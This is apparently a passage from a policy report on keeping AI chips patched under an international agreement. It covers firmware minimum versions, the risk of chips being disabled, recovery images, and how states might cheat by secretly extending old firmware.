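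States need much less control over chips to keep them patched than to switch them off. Once a chip's fuses set the minimum firmware version to 5, the chip can run without further permission and would keep working if the agreement collapsed. In an agreement based on verification alone, a state could also refuse to provide reports. The other states would see the refusal and could respond, but they could not switch off that state's chips.

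A state that buys its chips from abroad depends on a foreign company to fix future flaws, and the company's updates could contain a back door. Independent builds reduce the risk of a back door. To reduce the dependence, the company could deposit its source code with a body that both sides trust and commit to supplying patches for a fixed number of years. A state that expects a serious conflict with the company's home country may still find this inadequate.

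### Chips disabled by an excessive minimum

Raising the minimum firmware version too far, by mistake or as sabotage, could stop a country's AI chips from starting, possibly during a crisis. The chips would not start again until the signers supplied firmware with a high enough security version number (SVN). If the signers refused, the country might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

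The agreement can make such an accident less likely in several ways:

- The approving states sign the new minimum as well as the firmware, so no single state can raise it.
- The chip refuses to raise its minimum by more than one step per release.
- Owners update a small group of chips first and wait before continuing.
- The approvers sign a recovery image in advance and give every state a copy.

With a fleet of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, trying the change on 1% first would put $30 million of hardware at risk instead of $3 billion. The other 99% stay open to the old flaw during the trial, so it should last days rather than months. A limit of one step per release is reliable only if it is built into the boot ROM, so it is mainly an option for future chips.

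### Losing the way back

States may also object to losing the older version as an emergency fallback. However, a dishonest operator may want that same version to cheat on the agreement.

*Technical Options* considers a permanent fallback version that runs the chip at reduced performance and that no later update can revoke. This would protect owners from abusive updates, but nobody could fix a flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation, which a hostile owner would have no reason to give. A recovery image with the new SVN is safer, because the states can still block it later.

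If firmware expires, a failure to agree on the next version could stop all the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest preventing this by letting some of the approvers extend the life of the current version. This allows another form of rollback. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter update, secretly extend the old version, and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

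Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to block the extension until the others meet their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state could keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to future research. Attestation would reveal the old version on any chip that reports, so a state planning to use a secret extension would also have to keep those chips from reporting and explain why they were missing.
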